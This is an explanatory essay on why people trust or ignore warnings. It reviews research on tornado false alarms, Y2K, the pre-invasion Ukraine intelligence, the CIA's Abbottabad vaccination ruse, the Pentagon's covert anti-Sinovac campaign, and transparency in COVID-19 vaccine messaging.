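The cry-wolf effect is a fall in people's response to warnings after they have experienced false alarms. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that nobody observes a tornado in the warned area at the warned time. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that proved false). Other things being equal, a one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and injuries by 14 to 32 per cent. They estimated that reductions in the national ratio over the period had cut deaths by 4 to 11 per cent.

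These effects are large, but the two economists counted casualties and did not observe whether anybody ignored a warning. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) examined how people responded to warnings, using a telephone survey of 804 households in 17 counties, usually within a few weeks of a tornado or a warning there. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have protected themselves, with the odds falling by about 2 per cent for each extra percentage point. Yet those ratios did not predict how common people thought false alarms were. Nearly two thirds rated their frequency 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although most of their counties had ratios above 50 per cent.

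That is a strange form of the cry-wolf effect, since people seem to respond to false alarms they have not noticed. They may have picked up habits from neighbours without keeping count, or the counties may have differed in some other way. The ratio was the same for everyone in a county, so the 804 interviews contained at most 17 different ratios. Only 11 per cent of the households that the researchers tried to reach took part.

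A larger study, Lim, Liu and Egnoto's *Cry Wolf Effect* (2019), did not find the effect. It used four online surveys of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States, where tornadoes kill the most Americans. Neither the county's false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people had acted on a warning. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. On average, respondents estimated the ratio at 39 per cent, but it was about 87 per cent in their counties. They said they mostly felt relief and gratitude after a false alarm, and 58 per cent said they would be more likely to listen next time. The 58 per cent figure shows only what people expect of themselves, and the findings on past action rely on memory. Because the counties had such high false-alarm ratios, the surveys could also reveal little about what happens when false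 alarms are rare.

Research on hurricanes and floods, which Trainor and colleagues review, has mostly found no cry-wolf effect either. One reason may be that people often know why a warning failed. In the telephone survey, 41 per cent of households described a false alarm as a justified warning of something that did not happen as predicted, while 35 per cent described a warning given without good reason, and a few of these spoke of lies. People can often see why a mistaken warning of a coastal storm was justified. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) describes one storm in which a buoy measured waves of about ten metres, although the damage on each stretch of coast depended on the tide and the shape of the seabed. When a siren sounds because of a fault, there is no hazard to justify the alarm. In Carnation,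 a town downstream of a dam in Washington state, a resident told Nautilus that after repeated false soundings she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real.

### What happens when forecasters give the odds

An experiment can vary the number of false alarms while holding everything else constant. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students play the manager of a company that salts roads. On each of 60 nights, students saw a temperature forecast and a computer's advice, then chose whether to spend $1,000 of play money on salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if the road froze. Salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of frost was at least 20 per cent. They set the computer to advise salting at different thresholds, which changed the mistakes it made. Roads froze on 18 of the 60 nights.

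| Computer advises salt when the chance of frost reaches | Nights it advised salt | False alarms | Frosts it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 |

Students followed the advice less and made worse decisions at the 10 per cent threshold than at 20 per cent, which is evidence of a cry-wolf effect. But raising the threshold from 20 to 30 per cent to reduce false alarms did not significantly improve compliance or decisions. At 40 per cent, compliance fell again, perhaps because the computer was now missing most of the frosts.

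Stating the chance of frost beside the advice helped more. At the 20 per cent threshold, students who saw only the advice acted in line with it 11 per cent more often than a group who had no advice. Students who also saw the probability did so 20 per cent more often, and they made better decisions. People who know that a warning means a one-in-four chance of frost should expect no frost after three warnings in four, so one frost-free night does not show that the warning was wrong. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* argues similarly that people lose trust in volcano alerts fastest when they take them as yes-or-no predictions.

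The students risked only play money and a small cash prize, and the false-alarm ratios ranged only from 53 to 68 per cent, so the result may not hold for a warning that proves false 99 times in 100. Probabilities alone can also make people too relaxed about unlikely events. In an earlier version of the game, students who saw a probability without advice salted less than the others when the chance of frost was just high enough to justify salting. Adding advice largely corrected this, which suggests that a warning of an unlikely disaster needs to include both the odds and what to do.

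If forecasters issue fewer warnings to reduce false alarms, they miss more storms. Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and shorter notice lead to about the same number of deaths, so the weather service would gain little by trading one for the other. It later raised its threshold for issuing warnings anyway, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

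### When prevention makes a warning look false

A tornado warning does not change where the tornado goes, so forecasters can check afterwards whether their warnings were right. A terrorist who notices extra police may call off the attack, which makes a successful alert look like a false alarm. Shapiro and Cohen call this a fundamental paradox of terrorism alerts. Announcing a success does not solve this, since politicians have reason to claim one whether or not it happened. Public health has the same problem. *Challenges and Strategies for the Development and Implementation of Climate‐Informed Early Warning*, a review of systems that forecast outbreaks of diseases such as dengue, notes that people may doubt a warning when prevention succeeds and no outbreak follows. Commentators often call this the prevention paradox, although the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose had used the phrase for a different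 problem, that a measure can greatly benefit a population while offering little to each person in it.

The best-known example is the year-2000 computer problem. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they could read 2000 as 1900 and miscalculate ages, interest or expiry dates. In the late 1990s governments and companies warned of failures in banking, power and transport. By one common estimate, they spent $300 billion to $600 billion on repairs. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated.

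Sceptics of the Y2K repairs pointed out that Italy, Russia and South Korea had done much less than the United States or Britain and had also escaped serious trouble. Engineers replied that these countries relied less on old mainframe computers and benefited from software that American companies had already corrected. The lack of serious failures does not settle the matter by itself, and it is quite possible that the danger was real and some of the money was wasted.

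The evidence from before and after that night is better. In 1997 a Michigan grocer sued the supplier of its cash registers because they crashed when customers used credit cards that expired in 2000. Programmers could set a test machine's clock forward and see which systems failed. Some faults were not fixed in time, and a hospital laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women as a result. An agency can therefore defend a successful warning by keeping a public record of the faults it found and repaired. Without that record, people see only that no disaster happened, which is also what they would see if the warning had been baseless.

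### The warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine

In the winter of 2021–22, American and British officials published unusually detailed intelligence about Russia's plans for Ukraine. In December US officials described a plan involving up to 175,000 troops. In January Britain named a Ukrainian politician it said Moscow was considering as head of a puppet government. On 17 February 2022 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, told the UN Security Council that Russia would manufacture a pretext, hold theatrical emergency meetings and then attack with missiles, bombs and tanks, with Kyiv among the targets. Four days later Vladimir Putin held a televised meeting of his security council, and on 24 February Russia invaded.

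Blinken acknowledged that people remembered earlier intelligence that had proved wrong. He said he had come to prevent a war, not to start one, and would gladly accept the criticism if Russia did not invade. He was preparing his audience for the prevention paradox, something the officials behind the colour-coded alerts had not done.

Several things made these warnings easier to believe than those of 2002. Anyone could see the troops in commercial satellite photographs, and the predictions covered weeks, so officials who had invented them would soon have been embarrassed. Publishing the intelligence also risked showing Russia how the Americans were getting their information. And President Joe Biden had ruled out sending American troops to fight in Ukraine, whereas the case against Iraq supported a war that the Bush administration wanted. When the European Council on Foreign Relations polled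 seven countries that January, nearly three quarters of Poles and about half of the French and Germans thought a Russian invasion likely that year.

Some claims could not be checked. On 3 February US officials said that Russia planned to film a staged attack, with corpses and actors playing mourners, as an excuse for war. Matt Lee, an Associated Press reporter, asked the State Department's spokesman for evidence and reminded him of Iraq. The spokesman replied that the declassified statement was the evidence. No such film appeared, which could mean that the publicity had stopped it or that the plan had never existed. Press reports also gave 16 February as a possible date for the invasion, and the Russian foreign ministry mocked the West when that day passed without one.

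Some of the most important doubters were governments. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained in January that talk of imminent war was causing panic and damaging the economy, and in February he asked anyone with firm proof of an invasion date to share it. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv on the morning of the attack and had to leave by road. Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, later said French analysts had expected Putin to choose another course because conquering Ukraine would bring Russia such heavy losses. They were right about the losses. American officials had correctly predicted the invasion but expected Kyiv to fall within days.

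## Covert campaigns and the refusal of vaccines

American officials put their names to the warnings about Ukraine, so anyone could hold them responsible if no invasion came. In two earlier operations, other parts of the US government hid their identity while influencing people's decisions about vaccines. In 2011 the CIA used a vaccination drive in Pakistan to look for Osama bin Laden. In 2020 the US military began attacking a Chinese COVID-19 vaccine through fake social media accounts. The Pakistani case provides the best measured evidence of spillover, because two economists compared what parents did before and after they learned of the deception.

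### The vaccination drive in Abbottabad

In the summer of 2010 the CIA received intelligence that bin Laden might be living in a compound in the Pakistani city of Abbottabad. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) describes how the CIA tried to confirm this by comparing DNA from children in the compound with that of bin Laden's sister, who had died in Boston. The CIA recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, who hired health workers without telling them the campaign's real purpose. In March 2011 they began giving hepatitis B vaccine to children in a poor neighbourhood, and a few weeks later they moved to the rich suburb where the compound stood. One nurse reportedly got inside, but it is still unclear whether anyone collected DNA. The Pakistani health authorities did not know about the operation.

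American special forces killed bin Laden that May, and on 11 July 2011 *The Guardian* revealed the ruse. The news seemed to confirm what militants had been saying for years. According to *Islamist insurgency and the war against polio*, militants banned vaccination in Pakistan's North West Frontier Province in 2007 over rumours of a Western plot to make Muslims infertile, and that year the head of the vaccination campaign in one tribal district was assassinated. A Pakistani Taliban religious edict from June 2012 warned that "polio agents could also be spies" and named Afridi.

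### How far vaccination fell

Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann looked at whether vaccination fell further in some districts than in others after the news, because a simple before-and-after comparison could have reflected changes with other causes. They expected parents in districts with more support for Islamist parties to hear more of the Taliban's propaganda and to believe it more readily. They measured support by the 2008 vote for a coalition of Islamist parties, which won 3 per cent nationally but more than 20 per cent in some districts.

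The vaccination data came from two rounds of a government household survey, in 2010–11 and 2012–13, and covered 18,795 children under two, born between January 2010 and July 2012. The economists counted a child as vaccinated only if the interviewer had seen the vaccination card, since parents' memories are unreliable. Parents who accept the polio vaccine and the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus (DPT) mostly do so in the child's first three months. For those vaccines, the economists compared children born after the news broke with children born before March 2011, whose parents had mostly decided before the news broke, and left out children born in between.

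The table shows the share of children who had received a first dose, and how much further that share fell in districts where Islamist support was one standard deviation (a measure of spread) higher.

| First dose | Children who had it | Extra fall per standard deviation of Islamist support |
|---|---|---|
| Polio | 42.0% | 5.8 points |
| DPT | 45.3% | 5.4 points |
| Measles | 27.8% | 5.4 points |
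| All three | 24.9% | 5.7 points |

For the single vaccines, these falls amount to 12 to 20 per cent of the average. In the journal version of the study, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann find that vaccination fell by 23 to 39 per cent in a district at the 90th percentile of Islamist support relative to one at the 10th.

A rumour spread that the vaccine would sterilise girls in particular, and first doses of polio and DPT vaccine fell by about 3 points more for girls than for boys. Distrust also spread beyond vaccines. In districts with more Islamist support, parents of sick children became less likely to consult a doctor, and families more likely to use a traditional birth attendant.

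The comparison assumes that vaccination rates would have followed similar trends in all districts without the news, and they had done so before it. Government records show no drop in the number of polio drives in hostile areas, which is evidence against the explanation that vaccinators stopped visiting them. The Taliban's campaign of killing vaccinators also began only in July 2012, as the last children in the sample were being born. The results held when the economists allowed for armed conflict, mothers' schooling and local wealth, estimated from satellite images of lights at night.

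The study measures differences between districts, so it would miss a fall in vaccination that was the same everywhere. There is little sign of one, since vaccination hardly changed in the quarter of districts with the least Islamist support. The study's survey also left out the tribal areas on the Afghan border, where the damage may have been worse. *Eradicating polio in Pakistan* cites a survey in which only 25 per cent of people there trusted vaccinators, compared with 61 per cent in areas with little conflict.

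The economists also could not fully separate the effect of the ruse from that of the propaganda that exploited it. Pakistan's mainstream media covered the ruse widely but generally defended vaccines. Vaccination fell most in districts where many people did not get their news from those media, according to a 2013 survey. News of the ruse seems to have done the most harm where the Taliban or sympathetic clerics explained what it meant.

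The Abbottabad ruse helps to explain why parents came to doubt the vaccine as well as the vaccinator. As far as anyone knows, the hepatitis vaccine used there was real and safe, so the ruse was direct evidence of spying but not of sterilisation. But suppose a mother thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that her local preacher knows what vaccination drives are really for, and he has told her that vaccinators are spies and that the vaccine sterilises girls. If a preacher with inside knowledge would be right about the spying half the time, and one who repeats rumours would be right one time in twenty, the news from Abbottabad should raise her estimate of the chance that he has inside knowledge to 53 per cent, which gives her more reason to believe him about sterilisation too.

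### Attacks on polio workers

Militants killed nine polio workers in December 2012 alone, according to *Why We Must Provide Better Support for Pakistan's Female Frontline Health Workers*. Badizadegan and Thompson (2025), in *Collateral damage from violent incidents*, collected reports of violence linked to polio vaccination worldwide between 1998 and 2024. They found 362 incidents, with 359 deaths and 358 injuries, and 69 per cent of those casualties were in Pakistan. Incidents peaked at 51 in 2014, and the second-highest total was 42, in 2024. Attacks in Pakistan rose substantially after the CIA's operation, they found. They relied on news reports and incomplete registries, and they could not calculate the risk to each worker because they did not know how many people were vaccinating in each country.

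The militants objected to American drone strikes as well as to the ruse. Milbank Memorial Fund's *Global Polio Eradication* notes that soon after bin Laden's death, Taliban commanders banned polio vaccination in North and South Waziristan until the strikes stopped. *How Drone Strikes and a Fake Vaccination Program Have Inhibited Polio Eradication* (2017) found that the number of polio cases in Pakistan closely tracked the number of drone strikes between 2004 and 2012. Nine years of national figures are not enough to tell whether the strikes or the ruse mattered more. Still, when the Pakistani Taliban promised in April 2013 to leave polio drives alone, one of their conditions was that nobody use them for spying.

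Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann also found about 0.8 more polio cases a year in districts with one standard deviation more Islamist support, nearly double the average. This is weaker evidence than their vaccination figures because they had case numbers for only four years, including 2014, when attacks on vaccinators were at their worst.

In January 2013 the deans of twelve American schools of public health wrote to President Barack Obama to protest against the use of vaccination for espionage. The White House later announced that the CIA had promised not to use vaccination programmes as cover for gathering intelligence or genetic material. *Pentagon Stands by Secret Anti-Vaccination Disinformation Campaign in Philippines After Reuters Report* (2024) dates the promise to 2014. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the CIA is keeping its promise, so the promise's value depends on trust in the agency,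 which the use of vaccination for espionage had damaged.

### The Pentagon's campaign against Sinovac

The promise did not cover propaganda against vaccines or bind the armed forces. Interaksyon's *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024), which carries a Reuters investigation, traces a military campaign to spring 2020. Chinese officials had suggested, without evidence, that an American soldier might have brought the virus to Wuhan, and China was offering masks and vaccines to poorer countries. American commanders feared losing influence in the Philippines, where the Chinese company Sinovac would supply the first available vaccine.

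A psychological operations centre in Tampa, Florida, ran accounts that posed as Filipinos. Reuters found at least 300 accounts that matched former officials' descriptions. One typical post said the virus and the vaccine both came from China and urged readers not to trust China. In Central Asia and the Middle East, military accounts told Muslims that the vaccine contained pork gelatin. Sinovac said it did not, and many Islamic authorities said people could take the vaccine even if it did.

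At least six senior American diplomats objected to the campaign, but Mark Esper, the defence secretary, had signed a secret order in 2019 that allowed commanders to bypass them. "We weren't looking at this from a public health perspective," a senior officer involved told Reuters. Facebook warned the Pentagon in the summer of 2020 that its staff had easily identified the fake accounts. The White House ordered an end to the anti-vaccine messages in spring 2021, but Reuters found some that appeared later.

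The Pentagon did not deny the operation when Reuters published its findings in June 2024. A spokeswoman said the Pentagon ran such operations to counter "malign influence" and that its process was "deliberate, methodical, and comprehensive". Later that month the Pentagon sent the Philippine government a document that neither country has published. According to The Star's *US admits to Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024), the Pentagon used the document to admit that it had questioned Sinovac's safety and effectiveness and made "some missteps", and to say that oversight had since improved. A Pentagon spokesman then said an initial review had found that the military was not responsible for the posts Reuters had quoted, but he would not say whether contractors had posted them.

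Nobody seems to have measured whether the campaign reduced vaccination. Reuters had no comparison group, unlike the economists in Pakistan, and could not establish how many people saw the posts or whether anyone died because of them. Joel Schectman, one of its reporters, told Democracy Now! that the impact was impossible to measure. In June 2021 only 2.1 million of the country's 114 million people were fully vaccinated, but Sinovac's vaccine had arrived just three months earlier. Filipinos also had other reasons to hesitate, including a scare over a dengue vaccine introduced in 2016 and disputes with Beijing in the South China Sea.

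### What covert accounts gain

In 2022 Twitter and Meta gave Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory data on pro-Western accounts they had removed. *Unheard Voice* (2022) covers nearly 300,000 tweets along with material from Facebook and Instagram. The accounts used computer-generated faces and posed as independent news outlets, mostly to promote American interests and criticise Russia, China and Iran. Reuters later reported that the Pentagon had been reviewing some of these accounts.

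The average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets, and only 19 per cent of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers. The two most-followed Twitter accounts openly stated their connection to the US military. Two Facebook videos drew hundreds of thousands of views, but one was about an Uzbek farmer growing fruit in the desert.

Likes do not measure persuasion, since people may believe a post without reacting to it. Most of the material was also not about vaccines, and the fake Filipino accounts, which had tens of thousands of followers between them, may have done better. But if similar posts reached few people, the Pentagon gained little and probably put few Filipinos off vaccination directly. In that case, the exposure of the campaign may have done more damage than the posts, because news organisations around the world reported it.

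### How long the distrust lasts

In Pakistan, the effect of the ruse weakened within about a year. Children born after mid-2012 were less affected than those born just after the news. By then vaccinators were carrying books and videos in which religious authorities endorsed vaccines. This may explain the recovery, although Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann did not test it.

Distrust may last much longer when medical staff did the harm. From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, to study the disease. Alsan and Wanamaker (2016), in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, estimate that the public exposure of the study in 1972 reduced the life expectancy of Black men at age 45 by up to 1.5 years, about 35 per cent of the gap between Black and white men in 1980. They argue that the news made Black men, especially those living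 near Tuskegee, avoid doctors.

The estimate of 1.5 years is disputed. *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, a later reanalysis, accepts that the Tuskegee study could plausibly have caused mistrust but finds no credible evidence that it raised Black men's death rate. It criticises the assumptions and statistical methods behind the original result. It is reasonable to accept that the Tuskegee study gave Black Americans good reason for mistrust without accepting the estimate.

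The longest-lasting effect was found in central Africa. Between 1921 and 1956, French colonial governments sent medical teams to treat and prevent sleeping sickness. The teams examined villagers by force and injected them with drugs that had severe and sometimes fatal side effects. *The Legacy of Colonial Medicine in Central Africa* (Lowes and Montero, 2021) uses 30 years of archival records from five countries to map where the teams went. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Lowes and Montero estimate that 15 years of visits reduced a present-day index of vaccination by 24 percentage points and raised refusals of a blood test by 21 points. They also report that World Bank health projects are less successful in the areas the teams visited most.

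To separate the effect of the visits from other differences between places, they used variation in how likely people were to encounter tsetse flies. This works only if exposure to the flies affects vaccination today solely through the colonial campaigns. The campaigns were coercive and openly run by the government, so they are evidence of how long distrust of medicine can last, not of how long people remember a deception.

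### Who pays for a borrowed name

The CIA could use a vaccination drive as cover only because many Pakistani parents trusted vaccinators. Its agents used real health workers and real vaccine, so parents could not later tell an honest visit from a false one by looking. A vaccinator's assurance that she was not a spy gave a family little reason to trust her, because a spy would say the same. The deception therefore cast doubt on vaccinators who had taken no part in it, which is how distrust spread to the polio programme.

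After the operation, vaccinators still needed the trust of Pakistani parents, but the CIA did not. The people who approved the operation were therefore unlikely to suffer most of the harm it caused, and the health authorities who did suffer it had no chance to object. In the Philippines, American diplomats objected, but the Pentagon overruled them. Both operations also fail the publicity test, since neither would have worked if people had known who was behind it.

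The Pentagon posed as ordinary Filipinos. Now that people know this, they have some reason to suspect that a stranger who questions a vaccine is a foreign soldier or contractor, even when the stranger's doubts are sincere. Operations like this also make it easier to dismiss any inconvenient warning, including one about AI, as a "psyop".

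## Openness and persuasion in vaccine messaging

Health authorities that mention a vaccine's rare side effects may lead some people to refuse it, but those that keep quiet may look dishonest when the side effects come to light. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments on this dilemma with more than 13,000 people, half Danish and half American. Some participants read vague information about a COVID-19 vaccine, while others read open information about its good or bad features. The researchers then compared the groups' willingness to accept the vaccine, trust in the health authorities and belief in conspiracy theories.

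Openness about the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to accept it but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance, and it lowered trust and strengthened belief in conspiracy theories. An authority that hides a drawback to protect uptake may therefore lose trust without increasing uptake.

In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Michael Bang Petersen, who led the research, explains that people who notice vagueness suspect that someone is misleading them. A doctor can discuss a known side effect with someone who hesitates because of it, but more reassurance from the same authority is unlikely to satisfy someone who suspects it of a cover-up. Hesitation may also be temporary. Gavi's *Major study suggests transparent communication is key to vaccine uptake* reports that women were more likely than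 men to hesitate at first but less likely to remain unvaccinated.

Messaging can succeed even when it lowers acceptance. By the standard the US National Research Council's committee set in 1989, a person who understands a small risk and declines the vaccine has still been well served. *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* points out that people advocate openness for different reasons. Some expect it to raise uptake, some want to protect trust in science, and others think patients have a right to the facts whatever they decide.

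### Balanced and persuasive messages

Real health messages usually mix good and bad news, so *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared official texts with versions rewritten to inform readers without steering them. In April 2021 the researchers recruited 2,928 British adults under 50 who had not yet had a COVID-19 vaccine. One group read a text adapted from the National Health Service website, which encouraged vaccination and called the vaccines "safe and effective". Another read a longer version that presented vaccination as a personal choice, gave trial results and the frequency of common side effects, and stated that nobody knew how long immunity would last. A third group read a partly edited text.

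Readers rated the balanced text 5.39 out of 7 for trustworthiness and the persuasive one 5.28, a difference small enough to be chance. They were also about equally likely to want the vaccine after reading either text. But people who started out doubtful about the vaccines trusted the balanced text more, and it provoked less anger and less mental arguing. The most enthusiastic 14 per cent or so trusted the persuasive text slightly more. Most of the sample already thought well of the vaccines, so the doubters had little effect on the average.

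Kerr and colleagues then asked 1,034 British adults about building a nuclear power station, a subject on which opinion was more evenly divided. The persuasive text used extracts from government policy documents. Readers rated the balanced text as more trustworthy than the persuasive one (4.92 against 4.70) and trusted the producers of the balanced text more, but those who read the persuasive text were more likely to support the power station. In the vaccine experiment, by contrast, the balanced text had no measurable disadvantage.

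The effects were small, and the researchers could not tell which of their changes mattered because they made several at once. The texts were also unattributed. Readers who know a text comes from a ministry with a policy to defend may judge it more harshly, or may give the ministry more credit for including facts that hurt its case.

How an authority presents a side effect probably also matters. A study in eLife found that people in the United States and Britain were more willing to take a COVID-19 vaccine when simple statements compared the risk of side effects with other risks. Such comparisons can be an honest way to explain a number, but a writer who wants to steer readers can choose one that makes almost any risk look trivial.

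### After a confident claim fails

Ihlen, Fladmoe and Steen-Johnsen (2024), in *Uncertainty Communication in a High-Trust Society*, found contrary evidence. In May 2021 they gave nearly 2,000 Norwegians a short statement about COVID-19 vaccines. In one version, the speaker was "absolutely certain" that the vaccines protected people and said scientists had no doubt that they would reduce the spread of infection. In the other, the speaker believed that the vaccines worked but said scientists doubted how much they would reduce the spread. People trusted the certain version slightly more, especially when it came from the government or the public health institute.

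They judged the statement before anything had happened to test it. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) added such a test. In November 2020, 328 British adults imagined a government representative announcing a vaccine. Half heard that it was 60 per cent effective and would allow the government to lift restrictions. The other half heard that it was between 50 and 70 per cent effective, that the data did not allow a more precise figure, and that restrictions might end. Everyone then learned that the most reliable research put the figure nearer to 40 per cent.

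After the announcement, the two groups trusted the representative equally and were equally willing to have the vaccine. After the bad news, trust fell in both groups, but trust and willingness to have the vaccine fell further among people who had heard the confident version. The more cautious announcement was also wrong, since 40 per cent lies outside the range it gave. It seems to have helped because it prepared people for the figure to change. But the two announcements differed in several ways, so the range alone may not explain the result. The participants were also younger and better educated than the general population.

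American officials made a similar mistake in 2021, when they overstated how well COVID vaccines prevented infection. In March Rochelle Walensky, director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, said its data suggested that vaccinated people did not carry the virus. The agency qualified this within days. In July President Joe Biden said on television that vaccinated people would not get COVID. That month the CDC was investigating an outbreak in Massachusetts in which most of the infected people had been vaccinated, and it soon advised vaccinated people in badly affected areas to wear masks indoors again. The vaccines still gave strong protection against severe illness, and officials could have told people from the start that this was the benefit they were surest of.

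### Whether trust repays the cost

The usual argument for openness is that trust gained now will bring compliance in a later emergency. Suppose that disclosing a side effect lowers uptake from 80 to 76 per cent in the current campaign, and that the extra trust raises uptake by one point in each later campaign. If the campaigns matter equally, the authority needs four later campaigns to make up the loss. If the authority instead conceals the side effect, and there is an even chance that the public will find out and uptake in the next campaign will fall by ten points, the expected loss is five points, one more than the initial loss from disclosure.

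Both calculations assume that trust affects behaviour, which is hard to prove. People who trust health authorities are more likely to follow their advice, but other differences between them and people who don't may explain this. *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions* reports an experiment in which unvaccinated Germans read real statements that scientists had made during the pandemic. One group saw statements that had proved mostly correct, and the other saw statements by the same scientists that had proved incorrect. In a pretest, the choice of statements had considerably changed people's trust in science, but the researchers found no evidence that it changed participants' intentions to protect themselves.

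Batteux and colleagues found that trust in the government representative statistically accounted for part of the difference in willingness to be vaccinated after the bad news. But they randomly varied only the announcement, so something else it changed could explain the link. The evidence that openness protects trust is therefore stronger than the evidence that this trust later leads people to comply. A reading exercise can also hardly reproduce years of dealing with an agency. Vaccination fell in Pakistan after the CIA's ruse, so a serious betrayal can change behaviour even if a small change in trust does not.

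*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that almost 35 per cent of 763 vaccine-hesitant people remembered communication from scientists and politicians about COVID-19 making them more sceptical of vaccines in general, while about 12 per cent said it had made them more open-minded. Of the more sceptical, 91 per cent blamed messages they could not understand, and 61 per cent felt that important information was missing. People who already doubt vaccines may blame poor communication for views they would have held anyway. Still, more of them complained about clarity than about omissions, so an authority that disclosed everything could still fail them by writing unclearly.

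### Masks, herd immunity and fear

The best-known American reversal concerned masks. On 29 February 2020 the surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told people on Twitter to stop buying masks. He said they did not protect the general public and that health workers needed them. Many readers wondered why masks would protect a nurse but not a shopper. On 8 March Anthony Fauci, who led the government's infectious disease institute, said in a television interview that people had no reason to walk around with a mask. On 3 April the CDC recommended cloth face coverings for everyone.

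Officials said they changed their advice on masks partly because they had learned that people without symptoms could spread the virus, which made covering healthy-looking people more useful. That June, Fauci also said that health officials had worried about a shortage of masks for medical staff. Critics took this as an admission that he had told a noble lie to protect supplies. But he seems to have believed his early advice. In a private email on 5 February, before the shortage became a public issue, he told a former health secretary that masks were for infected people and that the kind sold in drugstores did little to keep the virus out. Officials were wrong to claim more certainty than they had and to mix a claim about evidence with a plea about supplies. They could have said that they did not know how much masks helped the public and that medical staff needed them first.

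Fauci managed the herd immunity figure more deliberately. Herd immunity is the point at which enough people are immune that an infection stops spreading. Early in the pandemic he put it at 60 to 70 per cent of the population, and by December 2020 he was giving figures of up to 85 per cent. He told *The New York Times* that month that he had raised the figure partly because of new science and partly because of polls. He had said 70 to 75 per cent when surveys suggested that only about half of Americans would take a vaccine, and when more people became willing, he thought he could nudge the number up. He believed the real figure was between 70 and 90 per cent but did not want to say 90.

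Each of those later figures fell within the range he thought possible, so none was false. But listeners could not tell whether the number had risen because the virus was harder to stop or because the public was readier for bad news. Once he had explained his method, they had reason to wonder whether he had adjusted other numbers too. Giving the range from the start would have told people what he knew, though a figure as high as 90 percent might have discouraged some by making the goal seem out of reach.

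In Britain the dispute was about the use of fear. On 22 March 2020, the day before Boris Johnson announced a national lockdown, SPI-B, a group of behavioural scientists advising the government, completed a paper on how to get more people to keep their distance from one another. The group wrote that many people did not feel personally threatened, perhaps because the low death rate in their age group reassured them. It recommended raising the perceived threat among the "complacent" with hard-hitting emotional messages, and telling people what they could do to reduce the threat.

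For an 80-year-old, such a message could make their fear match the danger. A healthy 25-year-old who thought the virus unlikely to kill them was right, so a campaign could raise their sense of personal threat only by making that belief less accurate. Government advertising also made the honest argument for them to stay at home, which was the danger to other people. In 2021 a group of psychologists and other critics complained to the British Psychological Society about the use of fear. Simon Ruda, a co-founder of the government's Behavioural Insights Team, later said the most far-reaching mistake of the pandemic response was the level of fear that officials had conveyed.

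It is hard to tell whether the frightening messages reduced trust, but researchers measured the effect of an official's conduct. In May 2020 newspapers revealed that Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, had driven about 260 miles from London to Durham during the lockdown. Daisy Fancourt, Andrew Steptoe and Liam Wright were surveying tens of thousands of people at the time. They found that confidence in the government's handling of the pandemic then fell clearly in England, while confidence in the devolved governments of Scotland and Wales did not fall in the same way. People in England had heard much the same message about staying at home as before, but their view of whether the people giving it meant it had changed.

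### Pausing a vaccine

In March 2021 several European countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine after reports of rare blood clots. The European Medicines Agency said on 18 March that its benefits outweighed its risks, and most countries soon resumed using it, but confidence in the vaccine did not recover. YouGov polls found that the share of people who thought it unsafe had risen since February from 43 to 61 per cent in France and from 40 to 55 per cent in Germany. In Britain, which had not suspended it, 77 per cent still thought it safe. Views of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines changed little.

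Germany's own advice may have added to the damage. The authorities first recommended AstraZeneca only for people under 65, because trials had included few older people, then dropped that limit in early March. At the end of the month, after more reports of clots in younger people, they recommended it mainly for people aged 60 and over. Each decision was a reasonable response to the evidence available, but someone who followed the news without the explanations would have seen the advice reverse within two months.

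The United States paused the Johnson and Johnson vaccine on 13 April, after six women among about 6.8 million recipients developed a rare blood clot, and lifted the pause ten days later. According to YouGov, the share of Americans who thought the vaccine safe fell from 52 to 37 per cent. Total vaccinations peaked at about 3.4 million a day in mid-April and then declined. Some commentators blamed the pause, but the timing alone does not show that it put people off vaccines in general. Johnson and Johnson supplied only a small share of American doses, and many of the people keenest to be vaccinated had already had a dose by then.

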